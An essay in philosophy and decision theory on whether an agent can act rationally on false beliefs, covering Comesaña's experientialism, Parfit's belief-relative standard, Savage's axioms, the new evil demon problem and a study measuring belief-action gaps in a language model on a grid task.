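# Can an Agent Act Rationally on False Beliefs? Bounded Rationality and Correct Prediction

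## What the question asks, with a worked choice

Human and artificial agents act on their beliefs about the world, which are sometimes false. Philosophers of action and epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, ask whether an act based on a false belief can still be rational. Economists, psychologists and designers of artificial agents also face this question, since they need an account of how to choose well without knowing everything. It is harder to answer for bounded agents, which have limited information, time, memory or computing power, because they will get some things wrong however careful they are.

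Tomás wants some candy, and Lucas offers him a marble that looks just like a piece of candy. Tomás puts it in his mouth. The philosopher Juan Comesaña uses this as one of the central examples in his book *Being Rational and Being Right* (2020). He concludes that Tomás both acts and believes rationally, a verdict Fernández-Vargas (2024) quotes in *Comesaña's Experientialism*. In a review also titled *Being Rational and Being Right*, Marushak (2023) agrees that this verdict is intuitive, even though the marble doesn't relieve hunger.

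Still, Tomás wanted candy and put a marble in his mouth. If choosing rationally means doing what gets you what you want, he chose irrationally.

### The terms

Part of the conflict comes from the word "rational", which people apply to both choices and beliefs. Instrumental rationality is choosing well given one's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting "suitable means" to one's ends, and much of the answer will depend on what "suitable" means. Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs well given one's evidence. Tomás seems reasonably rational in both senses. The thing looked like candy, he had no reason for suspicion, and eating it made sense if it was candy.

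He lacked accuracy, which is how close beliefs or credences come to the truth. Accuracy and epistemic rationality often go together, but a belief can have one without the other. Before Einstein, physicists believed that speeds simply add, so that a passenger walking forward on a moving train travels over the ground at the train's speed plus her own. That is false, but the error is too small to notice at the speed of a train. Comesaña writes in *A Plea for Falsehoods* that epistemologists until recently rejected any theory that implied those physicists were irrational, though some now dissent. Conversely, a person who picks the right answer by tossing a coin has an accurate belief but no good reason to hold it.

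Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone who is very slightly more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it will rise every morning for a week. Philosophers have proposed several ways to measure how accurate a credence is. These include the Brier score, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers. It is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain has an error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it stays dry.

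An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict its environment and the effects of its actions, whether or not the model is ever stated. A driver who brakes in time for a bend has a model of how her car slows down, even if she can't put it into words.

### The cinema or the park

A numerical example from Comesaña helps show where a false belief enters a choice. A woman wants to meet a friend this afternoon. He has told her he will be at the cinema if it rains and at the park if it does not. She cannot reach him now, and the two places are too far apart for her to try both. The weather report gives a 90% chance of rain, so her credence in rain is 0.9.

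Meeting her friend is worth 9 to her, wherever it happens. Being alone at the park is worth 8, since she likes the park anyway, and being alone at the cinema is worth 1. These numbers are utilities. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter, so doubling every number or adding a hundred to each would not change her choices.

| | Rain, friend at cinema (credence 0.9) | Dry, friend at park (credence 0.1) |
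|---|---|---|
| She goes to the park | 8 | 9 |
| She goes to the cinema | 9 | 1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U(A \wedge S_i) \times Cr(S_i)$$

Here A is an act, the S's are the possible states of the world that the agent takes into account, Cr is her credence in each state, and U is the utility of doing A when that state holds. (In this simple form, the formula assumes that her act has no influence on which state comes about. Her going to the cinema does not make it rain.) Standard decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. So:

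- Park: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1
- Cinema: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

She should go to the cinema, but only just. If r is her credence in rain, the park is worth 9 − r and the cinema 1 + 8r, and the two are equal when r is 8/9, or about 0.889. If the forecast had been 88%, the park would have been the better choice. She needs to be so confident of rain because choosing the cinema over the park gains her 1 if her friend turns up and loses her 8 if he does not.

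### Bad luck and false belief

Suppose she goes to the cinema, it rains, and he is there. This case raises no philosophical problem. Comesaña then varies it in two ways, and in both she ends up alone.

On the dry day, the forecast is sound, but it does not rain. Her friend goes to the park as he said he would, and she sits alone in the cinema with a utility of 1 when she could have had 9. Comesaña takes everyone to agree that her choice was still rational, and this seems hard to deny. She knew it might stay dry and included that possibility in her table with a weight of 0.1.

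In the case of the broken promise, it rains as the report led her to expect, but her friend goes to the park anyway. She is again alone at the cinema, with 1 when she could have had 9. But this time her table had no column for what happened, "rain, friend at park", because she believed what her friend told her, which was false. Comesaña thinks that most people, before doing any theory, would say she acted rationally here too. He calls this a starting point, and other philosophers reject it.

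The options of rain or no rain and cinema or park give four combinations, but her table has only two columns because she ruled out half of them before doing any arithmetic. She leaves out the state in which her friend breaks his word, just as she leaves out the one in which aliens abduct her on the way to the cinema, because she does not believe either will happen. In Comesaña's account of decision theory, outright beliefs determine which states go into the table, and credences then distribute probability among those states. Comesaña quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis on this point: "nothing is probable unless something is certain". The role of belief is easy to miss because the formula mentions only credences and utilities.

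The columns she leaves out can affect the result. The table below lists all four states, with her credences at different levels of trust in the promise. Before he says anything, she has no idea where he will be, and Comesaña represents this as an even chance of either place.

| Her trust in the promise | Rain, cinema | Rain, park | Dry, park | Dry, cinema | Park is worth | Cinema is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
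| No promise yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Credence 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 8.18 | 7.56 |
| Credence 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 8.108 | 8.136 |
| Outright belief | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

With a credence of 0.9 in her friend's word, which most of us would call trusting him, she should go to the park. She should choose the cinema only if her credence is above about 0.986. Anyone below that level goes to the park, and so would have met him on the day he broke his promise. But on ordinary days, when it rains and he does what he said, the doubter spends the afternoon alone at the park, with 8 instead of 9, so we can't yet conclude that she ought to have kept the extra columns. Nobody can keep every column anyway, because there is no end to the logically possible states of the world, and an agent that tried to weigh them all would never act.

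A false belief differs from a reasonable credence that turned out badly. Her credence of 0.9 in rain was inaccurate on the dry day, with a Brier error of 0.81, but it was not false, because a credence below 1 leaves open the possibility of no rain. The weather report also supported that credence. Her belief that her friend would do as he said, however, was false. That belief can also be described as a credence of 1, a substitute Comesaña accepts for anyone who dislikes talk of outright belief. Since her friend did not do as he said, her error was the largest that the Brier score allows.

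Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between belief and high credence. A person with a credence of 0.9 in rain may say "I believe it's going to rain", and Comesaña admits that it is hard to say whether a credence that high amounts to belief. If it does, then she had a false belief on the dry day. But that belief didn't affect her choice, because she still included the possibility of dry weather in her calculation.

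Tomás acted on a false belief in the full sense if it never occurred to him that the thing might not be candy, but he was merely unlucky if he gave the marble one chance in a thousand and ate anyway. Marushak makes a related point against Comesaña's use of the example, arguing that eating might have the highest expected utility even with the marble in the decision table, because a marble in the mouth is no great disaster and the chance of one is tiny. The act alone doesn't show which kind of mistake someone made, so we also have to know which possibilities they left out.

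### Three standards for judging the choice

Whether the cinema was a "suitable" means to meeting her friend depends on the standard we use. Derek Parfit distinguished three in *On What Matters*, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* sets out his definitions. He was writing about moral wrongness, but the standards apply to choices of any kind. On the belief-relative standard, we judge an act by the beliefs the agent has. On the evidence-relative standard, we judge it by the beliefs her evidence supports, whether or not she holds them. On the fact-relative standard, we judge it by how things are, whether or not she could know it.

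In a case from The Philosophers' Magazine, the verdict on an act can depend on whether we judge it by the agent's beliefs, his evidence or the facts. A man snatches a sweet from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement. Unknown to him, it contains a deadly poison. Judged by his beliefs, he has done something mean, although he has in fact saved the child's life. If he had also seen a label on the sweet reading "poisonous to infants" without drawing the obvious conclusion, his evidence would also have favoured taking it away, and only his beliefs would count against him.

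In the case of the broken promise, the woman was right by her own beliefs to go to the cinema, by 8.2 to 8.1. She was wrong by the facts, since the park would have given her 9 and the cinema gave her 1. She was also wrong by the facts on the dry day, when the park would again have given her 9. The fact-relative standard alone therefore cannot distinguish her bad luck from her false belief, because both choices were wrong by the facts.

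The evidence-relative verdict depends on details that the story leaves open. If her friend has always kept his word, and that entitles her to rule out his breaking it, the cinema was right. If his record supports only a credence of 0.9 in what he says, the park was right, even on an afternoon when he would have kept his promise. Whose evidence should count is also open to some dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality notes that it might be the agent's, that of the person who says what she ought to do, or that of a third person assessing the claim. A neighbour who saw the friend set off for the park in the rain could truly say, on his own evidence, that she ought to go there. The standard defined above concerns her evidence, which does not include what the neighbour saw.

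Philosophers disagree over which of these standards deserves the word "rational". The facts alone seem a harsh standard. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, discuss the philosopher John Broome's example of Lois, who has a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she has no idea it is there, so it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Choosing between beliefs and evidence is harder. Suppose that the friend has lied so often that his word is no evidence at all, and that the woman believes him anyway. Her evidence then supports the top row of the table, where the park beats the cinema by 8.5 to 5, but her beliefs still favour the cinema.

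## The view that an agent's own beliefs set the standard

On the belief-relative standard, the woman who trusts a habitual liar still acts rationally when she goes to the cinema. Her mistake was taking his word for it earlier, and people who hold this view can criticize her belief as harshly as they like without faulting her choice.

### Hume, Williams and Parfit

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason can never oppose a passion, by which he meant any desire or emotion. Passions such as anger and thirst don't represent the world as being one way or another, so they can't be false, and Hume held that only something that can be false can conflict with reason. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

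Hume then acknowledged that we call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when we misjudge causes and effects and choose means that won't achieve our end. Tomás, with his marble, fits both descriptions. But Hume thought this was imprecise, since even then "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." As evidence, he observed that correcting the judgment is enough to end the desire. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once you convince him otherwise.

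Hume only partly agrees with the modern view, because he counts a judgment as unreasonable simply for being false. Most philosophers today would say that Tomás judged reasonably and was wrong. They still agree with Hume that the error lies in the judgment, not in the action based on it.

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if the man drinks it, the explanation has the same form as it would if the bottle contained gin, since he wanted gin and thought this was it. Williams concluded that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that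 the act would satisfy it. The man therefore has no reason to drink the petrol, but if he does, Williams says, he is "relative to his false belief, acting rationally".

Derek Parfit turned this split between reasons and rationality into a general view in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001). He holds that facts give us reasons, while the rationality of our acts depends on our beliefs. If he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save your life and you don't know that, you have most reason to take it, but taking it would be irrational.

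In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagines that you meet a poisonous snake and believe that you must run to survive, when in fact only standing still will save you. He holds that you ought rationally to run (passage quoted in Kiesewetter 2012, *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*). Parfit calls the danger you think you would escape by running an apparent reason, meaning something that would be a reason if your belief were true.

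The test for any act is therefore whether the facts would give sufficient reason for it if they were as the agent believes. Tomás passes, and so does the woman with the lying friend. A man who drinks from the bottle believing that it contains petrol, with no wish to poison himself, fails.

Parfit accepted the implication that if a man smokes because he irrationally believes it is good for his health, his belief is irrational but his desire to smoke is not. In *Inherited Irrationality* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses a draft of this passage and objects that the irrationality spreads beyond the belief. The man's irrationality has a great deal to do with his smoking, whereas it would have nothing to do with his eating if he formed the silly desire over dinner. Chappell would still call him foolish for smoking against all his evidence even if smoking turned out to be healthy.

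Parfit granted that one belief can inherit irrationality from another but denied that acts inherit it too. His reason was that the smoker's only mistake is to ignore his evidence, and he does not make that mistake *in* smoking. In *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009), Chappell replies that getting the facts wrong does differ from responding perversely to the facts as one sees them, but that both can make an act foolish. This seems right about the ordinary sense of "irrational", which is the sense Parfit said he was using. Anyone who agrees with Chappell will want to require that beliefs fit the evidence, which is a different view from one on which the agent's own beliefs set the standard.

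Parfit's test has a more technical problem when the agent is unsure. In his own example, 100 miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with an even chance of each. Flooding the empty shaft saves all of them, flooding the other kills them all, and flooding both saves 90 wherever they are. You should clearly flood both. But your beliefs are already true, and the facts favour flooding only the empty shaft, so imagining that your beliefs are true gives the wrong answer, as Kiesewetter points out. Expected utility gives the right one, since flooding a single shaft saves only 50 miners on average.

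### Credences from preferences

Comesaña calls decision theory the contemporary descendant of the Humean view, with preferences in place of desires and credences in place of beliefs. The theory uses numbers for credences and utilities, but it is not obvious where these numbers come from. Few people could say whether being alone at the park is worth 8 to them or 7. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both credences and utilities from a person's preferences alone.

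Savage treats an act as a list of consequences, one for each possible state of the world, and has a person rank all acts. As Suppes explains in *The Measurement of Belief*, Savage's first axiom requires the ranking to cover every pair of acts and to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second extends this to rankings within a limited set of states. For example, if two acts have the same consequences on dry days, their ranking should depend only on their consequences on rainy days. Other axioms require that a consequence have the same value in every state, and that the size of the prize not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on.

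Credences then come from bets. Offer the woman a prize if it rains, or the same prize if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. If she prefers the bet on rain when 89 of the balls are red and the bet on the bag when 91 are, her credence in rain is about 0.9. (Savage does without the bag. He assumes that she can divide the possible states as finely as she likes, and builds a measuring scale out of events that she considers equally likely.)

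Once we know her credences, we can work out her utilities from her preferences between gambles. We can set the scale by giving meeting her friend a utility of 9 and sitting alone at the cinema a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between being alone at the park for certain and a gamble with a 7/8 chance of meeting him and a 1/8 chance of sitting alone at the cinema, then being alone at the park has a utility of 7/8 × 9 + 1/8 × 1 = 8. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms has exactly one set of credences, and one set of utilities up to a choice of scale, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

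The axioms only constrain how her preferences fit with one another. They don't require her credences to be accurate or to match her evidence. A second woman might hear the same forecast and have the same utilities, but give rain a credence of 0.1. For her the park is worth 8.9 and the cinema 1.8, so she goes to the park. Her preferences satisfy every axiom that the first woman's do. Savage accepted this. *Unsolicited Discussion on Statistics, Epistemology, and Objective Bayesianism* quotes his definition of the view he called personalistic, on which two reasonable people with the same evidence can differ in their confidence.

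### Why only beliefs can guide a choice

The main argument for leaving accuracy out of the standard is that a fact can influence a decision only if the agent has some belief about it. Parfit's canal turns out to be frozen, which is an excellent reason not to jump, but the agent hasn't noticed the ice, so it cannot affect his decision. Telling him to act on the facts instead of his beliefs would not help, because he would act on what he takes to be the facts and jump. If a standard of rational choice has to be one that an agent can follow while choosing, it seems it must work with the beliefs the agent has.

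The argument is strong against the fact-relative standard. It is weaker against the evidence-relative one, since the agent can often look again at her evidence, and Parfit himself wrote that we must decide on the basis of our beliefs "and on the available evidence". It also assumes that the standard we use to judge a choice has to be one that the agent could have used to make it. A chess teacher can call a move bad because of a reply that the pupil had no chance of seeing. (She might not call the pupil irrational, though.)

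Kiesewetter also asks why we should care about apparent reasons if, as Parfit says, they don't count in favour of any act. We can ignore what we would have reason to do if a stranger's beliefs were true. On the guidance argument, our own beliefs may be different because they are the only ones we can use to guide our actions. Kiesewetter doubts that anyone can explain why our own beliefs matter and a stranger's don't without appealing to actual reasons. If he is right, our beliefs affect what we have reason to do, and Parfit's division between reasons and rationality fails.

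In *Reasons and rationality*, John Broome argues against defining rationality as a correct response to beliefs about reasons. He keeps the more modest principle that if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it. Someone who runs from the snake, believing he ought to, meets this requirement even though running will kill him.

### The moon and the cheese

A woman is 99.9% certain that the moon is cheese. She sells her house to fund a mining expedition because she has correctly worked out that this has the highest expected utility given her credences. Her preferences are coherent. If that is enough for rationality, she is as rational as any astronomer, which is hard to accept.

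One reply is that evidence will change her mind. In a talk to statisticians, Savage included in his account of inference the way evidence often leads people to practically identical opinions, and theorems support this hope. Suppose she takes readings of the moon's surface, and each "rock" reading is four times as likely if the moon is rock as if it is cheese. Her odds on cheese start at 999 to 1, and by Bayes' rule each "rock" reading divides them by four. After five "rock" readings in a row her credence in cheese is just below a half, and after ten it is about one in a thousand. An astronomer who started at one in a thousand would then be at about one in a billion. Their credences began 0.998 apart and are now within 0.001 of each other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. If two agents give zero probability to the same events, each is certain that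 their forecasts will become as close as you like as their shared evidence grows.

This helps less than it seems to, because the theorems describe the long run and she sells her house today. There is also no fixed number of readings after which every coherent agent will have given up a false belief, since for any number, some coherent agent could start with a credence extreme enough to still hold the belief.

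The theorems also assume that the agents partly agree at the start. An agent whose credence in the cheese hypothesis is exactly 1 will never change it, whatever the readings. In the example, the woman and the astronomer also agreed on how likely each reading was under each hypothesis. If she thinks that lunar cheese has a crust that looks just like rock, then for her a "rock" reading is equally likely under both hypotheses, and her odds stay at 999 to 1 however many readings she sees. The axioms allow her opinion about the crust, which is just another credence.

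So convergence can't rule out absurd credences. A defender of the belief-relative standard would do better to reply as Parfit does about the smoker, that the woman's choice is rational but her belief is badly flawed. That reply is consistent, but it makes calling her choice rational much weaker praise than it sounds.

### Telling a false belief from a bad choice

To apply the belief-relative standard to someone else, we have to know what she believes, and her behaviour may not reveal it. The woman goes to the cinema and her friend is at the park. Each of these pairs would make the cinema her best choice:

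| What she believes | What she wants |
|---|---|
| He is at the cinema | To meet him |
| He is at the park | To avoid him |
| He is at the park | To see the film, with or without him |

In the first row she has a false belief, and in the other two she has made no mistake. A fourth possibility is that she knew he was at the park, wanted to meet him, and went to the cinema out of habit. Only in that case did she choose badly given her own beliefs and goals. With enough freedom to invent beliefs and goals, an observer can make any act look rational, so the standard can't show that an act is irrational until something other than the act establishes what the agent believed and wanted.

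More observations help identify an agent's credences, but even a complete ranking of acts doesn't determine them. One person might have a credence of 0.9 in rain. Another might have a credence of 0.5 but care 1.8 times as much as the first about everything that happens on rainy days and 0.2 times as much about everything that happens on dry days. The two will rank every act identically, because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Savage gets a single set of credences only because he assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

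Researchers can also examine an artificial agent's internal workings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate inaccurate beliefs from failures to act on accurate ones. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs in which the language model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At every step, the model saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down.

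To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from its internal activations. To estimate its goals, they worked backwards from its moves to the values that best explained them, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. They then calculated how much each move lost compared with the best move available given the decoded beliefs:

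$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here q is the decoded belief about the current state s, T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to, and g is the inferred value of that state. R is zero when the model makes the best move according to its own beliefs, so R measures the model's rationality by the belief-relative standard.

The researchers measured R twice, once when they forced the model to move before any reasoning and once after it had reasoned. The average fell from 0.467 to 0.268, which means the moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning. On the 2,465 steps where the probes decoded the state correctly both times, R fell from 0.514 to 0.288, so a gap remained even where the decoded beliefs were right. The decoded beliefs became less accurate after reasoning, so greater precision does not explain the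 better fit. On states that the probes had not seen in training, they found the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

In a separate analysis, the researchers tracked which move the model favoured and asked it factual questions about the grid as it reasoned. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the model's answers about the current state changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

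These numbers depend heavily on the inferred values. On states held out from the fitting, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's goals. The probes avoid half of the problem in the table above because they don't infer beliefs from behaviour, but the goals are still inferred from the moves being assessed.

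A successful probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. When Okcu and colleagues edited the activations to push the model towards a particular move, they succeeded 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random edit of the same size. These results all come from one fairly small model on one fixed grid, and Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

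The clearest cases are three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the square, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. This looks like a bad choice rather than a false belief. But the researchers asked in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only then and not used it when it moved.

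## The view that a false belief will do if the evidence supports it

The woman who sells her house to mine cheese on the moon passes the belief-relative standard but fails the evidence-relative one. Tomás passes both, because everything he could see supported his false belief that the marble was candy. The evidence-relative standard therefore requires beliefs to be supported by evidence, not just coherent, but they needn't be true. Comesaña has defended this standard at length.

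### From rational acts to rational beliefs

1. If someone acts rationally on a belief, then it is rational for that person to have the belief.
2. Someone can act rationally on a belief that is false.
3. So it can be rational to have a false belief.

Fernández-Vargas reports that Comesaña, in his book, calls the first line Fumerton's principle, after the philosopher Richard Fumerton. "Acts" doesn't include forming beliefs here, because otherwise the second line would assume the conclusion. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Parfit rejects Fumerton's principle because he thinks an act can be rational however badly founded the belief behind it is. Philosophers who hold that we should act only on what we know deny that anyone can act rationally on a false belief.

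Comesaña defends rational action on false beliefs partly by analogy. The woman's choice on the dry day shows that a rational act can fail to produce the best outcome. He thinks truth is to belief roughly what the best outcome is to action, so it should also be possible for a rational belief to be false. The analogy is suggestive at best, because the woman had at least allowed for the possibility of a dry day.

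Comesaña and McGrath, in *Having False Reasons*, offer a better argument, using a milder version of Williams's story about the gin and the petrol. Bernie is at a party where the counter holds glasses of gin and tonic and bottles of a good Belgian ale. He slightly prefers the gin and tonic, so he reaches for a glass. In one version the glass contains gin and tonic, and in the other the bartender forgot the gin, so it contains only tonic. Bernie believes in both versions that he is reaching for a gin and tonic, and he seems equally rational in both. If so, Comesaña and McGrath argue, then in the second version he had a false reason for his act.

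To make sense of false reasons, defenders of this view distinguish the reasons there are from the reasons a person has. If a fire has just started in your building, there is a reason for you to leave, but you don't have that reason if you know nothing about the fire. Bernie, by contrast, has a reason to take the glass even though there is no reason for him to take it.

Some true fact might instead give Bernie a reason in both versions, such as the fact that he believes the glass contains gin and tonic, that it probably does, or that it has a slice of lemon on the rim. Comesaña and McGrath reply that Bernie isn't thinking about his own beliefs or about lemons, and that these facts favour the glass less strongly than the presence of gin would. If these were his reasons, the ale might be the better choice, since he knows that the bottle contains it, and it would be odd to tell the deceived Bernie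 that he ought to have had the ale.

Comesaña and McGrath conclude that talk of someone's reason normally presupposes that the reason is true but doesn't entail that it is. "Sally's reason for turning down the job was that she had another offer" suggests that she did have one, which seems to count against false reasons. But a speaker can add "you see, she falsely believed she had another offer" without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she said that Sally knows John broke the vase and then added that no one broke it.

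### The deceived twin

In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen described someone who, unlike Bernie, is wrong about nearly everything and not just one drink. Philosophers now call the case the new evil demon problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes an imaginary twin who has the same experiences as you, seems to remember the same things, and reasons as you do. A powerful demon, of the kind Descartes imagined, produces all her experiences, so her beliefs about the world around her are false. Descartes used the demon to ask how we can know that we are not deceived. The newer problem is whether, assuming we are not deceived, the twin's beliefs are any less justified than ours. Most epistemologists who have discussed the case think they are not.

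Lehrer and Cohen wrote about belief, but the twin also makes choices. When it looks to her as if it is raining, she reaches for what looks like an umbrella. If rational action required true beliefs about one's surroundings, she could hardly do anything rational, even though she reasons as well as we do.

The case was a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. The twin's processes are unreliable. Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, first replied that the process must be reliable in "normal worlds", which match our general beliefs about the actual one. Critics objected that clairvoyance could then never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked. Goldman later called the twin's beliefs "weakly" justified, meaning that she is blameless in holding them despite the unreliable process.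 Laurence BonJour answered that the twin intuitively seems at least as justified as we are.

Comesaña himself proposed another repair in 2002, and Ernest Sosa proposed a similar one. On their account, the twin's beliefs are justified in the sense that she forms them by methods that would be reliable if no demon were interfering. This keeps some connection between rationality and accuracy, but the accuracy is what her methods would achieve without the demon.

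A minority, including Jonathan Sutton, deny that the twin's beliefs are justified. Cohen's argument against this, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that a person whose belief fits the available evidence should not be responsible "for circumstances beyond his ken". That seems right about blame. But when we excuse people for doing something wrong in innocent ignorance, the act is still wrong, so the twin's blamelessness doesn't settle whether her beliefs are justified.

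One can also accept the usual verdict on the twin without thinking that she has the same evidence as us. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends the view that our evidence includes publicly known facts about the world, which she lacks. This view doesn't limit evidence to knowledge, so even radically deceived thinkers can often have justified beliefs about their surroundings.

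### The Ouija board

If false beliefs can be good enough to act on, one might wonder why the agent's belief has to be rational. Comesaña imagines that the woman relies on a Ouija board for her belief that her friend will be at the cinema. On Parfit's view, it is still rational for her to go there.

Comesaña sees no good reason for Parfit's view that beliefs can inherit irrationality but acts can't. An act that inherits irrationality needn't be irrational in the way a belief is. Someone who wants water and drinks from a glass that he rationally believes contains gin acts irrationally in the ordinary practical sense. The woman's trip to the cinema can be irrational in that same sense, though the irrationality comes from a bad belief rather than a bad fit between belief and act.

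Parfit's defenders have an awkward question for this view, which Comesaña raises on their behalf. If going to the cinema isn't rational for her, given that she believes her friend is there and wants to meet him, what is? His answer depends on a distinction between two ways of assessing acts:

- An act is rational *ex ante* if it has the highest expected utility given the beliefs and credences that it is rational for her to have, whether or not she has them.
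- An act is rational *ex post* only if it has the highest expected utility given beliefs and credences that she actually holds for good reasons.

Suppose that her friend also told her he would be at the cinema, but she ignored him and listened only to the board. Going to the cinema is then rational ex ante, because her friend's word supports it, but not ex post, because she goes there because she believes the board. If the board is her only source of information about where he will be, the rational act ex ante is to go to the park. In both cases, nothing she does can be rational ex post until she changes her mind. Likewise, if she gets her 0.9 credence in rain from the board, that credence isn't rational ex post, even though the weather report supports exactly that number.

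So Comesaña accepts that people can face rational dilemmas, in which whatever they do is irrational. He finds this kind tolerable because an act that is rational ex ante is always available, and because the woman caused her own dilemma. He compares her to someone who makes two incompatible promises, not to someone who makes one promise and can't keep it through no fault of his own. She can also escape the dilemma by forming her beliefs on better grounds.

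This doesn't help her much while she still believes the board. Something more seems wrong with a woman who believes her friend is at the cinema, wants above all to meet him, and goes to the park anyway. Comesaña and McGrath can explain this by separating substantive rationality from structural rationality, which concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who believes against the evidence that the earth is flat, and that a flat earth isn't round, is structurally required to conclude that the earth isn't round, but that doesn't make the conclusion rational to hold. Likewise, the woman's attitudes clash if she believes the board and stays away from the cinema, but going there isn't substantively rational. Much of the dispute with Parfit is then about which of the two should be called simply "rational". Comesaña's usage seems better if we want to know whether someone chose well,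 and not just consistently.

### Evidence that can be false

To apply the evidence-relative standard, we need to know what someone's evidence is. Comesaña contrasts two common answers with his own. Factualism holds that our evidence is what we know, and Psychologism holds that it consists of our experiences or of facts about them. As Marushak explains, on both views Tomás's evidence is compatible with Lucas holding a marble. Tomás doesn't know that it is candy, because it isn't, and his experience of something that looks like candy could just as well come from a marble. It is then hard to say why he may ignore the possibility that it is a marble when he decides what to do.

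Comesaña's own view, which he calls Experientialism, is that evidence is the content of experience. When something looks like candy to Tomás, and nothing else he is justified in believing undermines that impression, his evidence is that this is candy. He doesn't infer it from how things look. His evidence is false, but it rules out that the object is a marble, so his decision table has no column for that possibility.

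Evidence then fixes credences. In Comesaña's theory there is a single correct probability function, Pr, which measures how plausible every claim is before any evidence comes in and how strongly any body of evidence supports it. If E is all of someone's evidence at a time t, her credence in a claim p should be

$$Cr_t(p) = \Pr(p \mid E_t)$$

This is far stricter than Savage's axioms, and it rules out the credences of the woman who is sure that the moon is cheese.

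The theory also allows a false proposition to stop being part of your evidence. Suppose you see someone put one black ball and one red ball into an urn. You then draw a ball, note its colour and put it back, 10,000 times, and every ball is black. If there were a red ball in the urn, the chance of this would be 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000, so you should start to doubt what you saw. But on the usual Bayesian rule, anything you learn as evidence gets a credence of 1 and keeps it forever, so you would have to stay certain of the red ball and put the draws down to luck. On Comesaña's rule, you condition Pr each time on the evidence you have now, which by the end no longer includes the proposition that a red ball went into the urn.

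Inferred conclusions never count as evidence in this theory, however well supported they are. Suppose a friend's promise justifies a credence of 0.9 that he will keep it. If the woman could infer that he will and then treat that conclusion as evidence, her credence would rise to 1, and her best choice would switch from the park to the cinema without her learning anything new.

Comesaña's theory doesn't settle the case he begins with, the broken promise, because he leaves open which account of testimony is right. If we can believe what people tell us as directly as we believe our eyes, then what he promised is part of her evidence, and it was rational for her to go to the cinema. If we infer it from the fact that they said it, her evidence is only that he said so, and the park may have been the rational choice.

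The claim that we should be certain of what we see has also drawn criticism. Before looking at a ball, you may give some small credence to its looking red without being red. Comesaña accepts that once it looks red, and nothing counts against the impression, you should be certain that it is red. But you could have predicted that you would end up certain whether the ball was red or only looked red, and it isn't clear why anyone should plan to form beliefs that way. Littlejohn and Dutant (2021), in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false*, argue that views that allow false evidence can't explain why we should plan to update on our evidence. White (2023), in *Evidence and truth*, points out that on Comesaña's view false evidence isn't even very rare, yet I can be rationally sure that I have none right now. White thinks this may seem too good to be true.

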